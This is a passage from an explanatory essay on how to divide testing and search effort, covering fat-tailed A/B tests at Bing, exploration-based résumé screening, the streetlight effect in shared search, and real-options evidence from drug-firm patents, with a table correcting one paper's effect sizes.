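Cheaper testing also raises the question of how to divide a testing budget. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo and colleagues (2020) studied this question for A/B tests, in which a company shows a new version of a product to some users and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. The best division depends on whether most of the gains come from ordinary ideas or from rare, very good ones.

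A company that can experiment on 10,000 users could test one idea on all of them or 100 ideas on 100 users each. If the measured effect on a single user has a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 0.1 for the single idea and 1 for each of the 100 ideas. For simplicity, these figures ignore the users needed for comparison.

| Type of idea | One large test | 100 small tests |
|---|---|---|
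| 30% chance of a gain of 0.1, otherwise a loss of 0.1 | 0.016 | Almost 0 |
| 1% chance of a gain of 10, otherwise a loss of 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 |

Both types of idea are unpromising, since adopting one untested would lose money on average. A small test of the first type is too noisy to change the company's decision, no matter how many new ideas it tests this way. With the second type, a success is so large that even a small test reveals it, so the company should try as many ideas as it can.

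Azevedo and colleagues examined past experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and found that the best 2% of ideas accounted for about three quarters of the gains. They concluded that Bing could benefit from testing more ideas with fewer users each. This conclusion comes from a model fitted to past results, so it doesn't show what would happen if Bing changed its policy. Ideas that staff had not thought worth testing may also be worse than those in the data.

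### Little-known applicants

Employers face the same choice when deciding whom to interview. Pallais's experiment showed that a first job can reveal good workers the market has overlooked. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) asked whether a firm could use this idea to choose applicants for its own jobs.

"Hiring as Exploration" compares two kinds of algorithm for screening résumés for professional jobs at a large American company. One picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The other added a bonus for applicants whose prospects were uncertain because the firm had seen few people like them, as an upper-confidence rule does in a bandit problem. Applicants chosen by either algorithm had higher hiring rates than those chosen by the firm's own screeners. The first algorithm chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than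 the screeners did, while the second increased diversity.

An applicant with average prospects can therefore be worth an interview if the result will help the firm judge later applicants. But the firm did not use the algorithms to choose whom to interview, so Li and colleagues had to use the records of those it did interview to estimate how applicants would have done. They did this partly by comparing lenient and strict screeners. They measured success mainly by whether the firm hired the person. This measures agreement with the firm's interviewers, who may misjudge unfamiliar applicants.

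### When a decent option discourages search

Knowing about one fairly good option gives a searcher a better fallback, so fewer of the other options are worth testing. This does not harm a single decision-maker, because free information never lowers the expected value of the best plan. But it can harm a group whose members learn from one another's searches.

Suppose ten researchers choose among ten projects in each of four periods, and everyone sees the results. One project is worth 100 per period to each person working on it, one is worth 60 and the rest are worth nothing. If the researchers know nothing about the projects and each try a different one, they find the best project in the first period and can all work on it for the other three. Each then earns 16 + 3 × 100 = 316 on average.

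If the group's members know from the start which project is worth 60, each can earn 240 by staying with it. Someone who tries one of the other nine can expect only 204, so nobody does. Yet the trial would reduce that person's earnings by 49 in the first period and raise the group's later earnings by an average of 133.

Hoelzemann and co-authors call the tendency to search where information is already available the streetlight effect, after the joke about the man who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* reports an online experiment that randomly varied whether people knew the value of one project in advance. Knowing about a middling project could lower individual earnings by 17% and the chance of finding the best project by 54%. The randomisation supports a causal claim about this game. The paper's evidence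 from genetics, where data on moderately promising genes seems to have delayed better discoveries, is only suggestive, because scientists don't choose at random which genes to study first.

### Second patents in a new field

Real-options theory predicts that firms will make small investments in uncertain fields to keep open the chance of larger ones. In *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies* (2004), McGrath and Nerkar looked for this pattern in data on 31 drug firms from 1979 to 1995. The firms obtained a first patent in a field new to them 7,654 times, and followed it with a second 4,013 times. A first patent might be luck, so they treated the second as a sign of deliberate investment.

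Firms obtained a second patent sooner when the first was broad and when more competitors were active in the field, and later when they had already entered many other fields. These results are consistent with the theory, but the effects are much smaller than the paper states. The paper calculated the effect of a 10% increase in a measure from the measure's whole value after the increase instead of the increase alone. The last column corrects this using the paper's own estimates and averages.

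| Measure, raised by 10% | Change in the rate of second patents, as printed | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the first patent | +6.6% | +0.6% |
| Technical classes the first patent covers | +6.5% | +0.6% |
| New fields the firm has already entered | −37.9% | −4.2% |
| Patents per competitor in the field | +51.6% | +3.9% |
| Number of competitors in the field | +28.3% | +2.3% |

Even the corrected figures are weak evidence that firms value options. According to the theory, uncertainty makes a small first investment more attractive when the expected benefit stays the same. But a broad patent may have a higher expected benefit as well as a more uncertain one, so a firm that looked only at averages would also want to build on it. A firm that has entered many fields may simply have run out of money or scientists.

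Competition is even harder to interpret. Rivals may be a sign that a field is promising, or a reason to hurry before they patent everything of value. They may also have entered for the same reason as the firm, such as a recent scientific discovery. Being able to learn from rivals' research should make a firm more inclined to wait, as it does for testers who share results, but this effect can't be separated from the others in the data. Patents also record only research that succeeded. A firm that tested a new field, found nothing and left would be using its option as the theory recommends, but it would not appear in the data.
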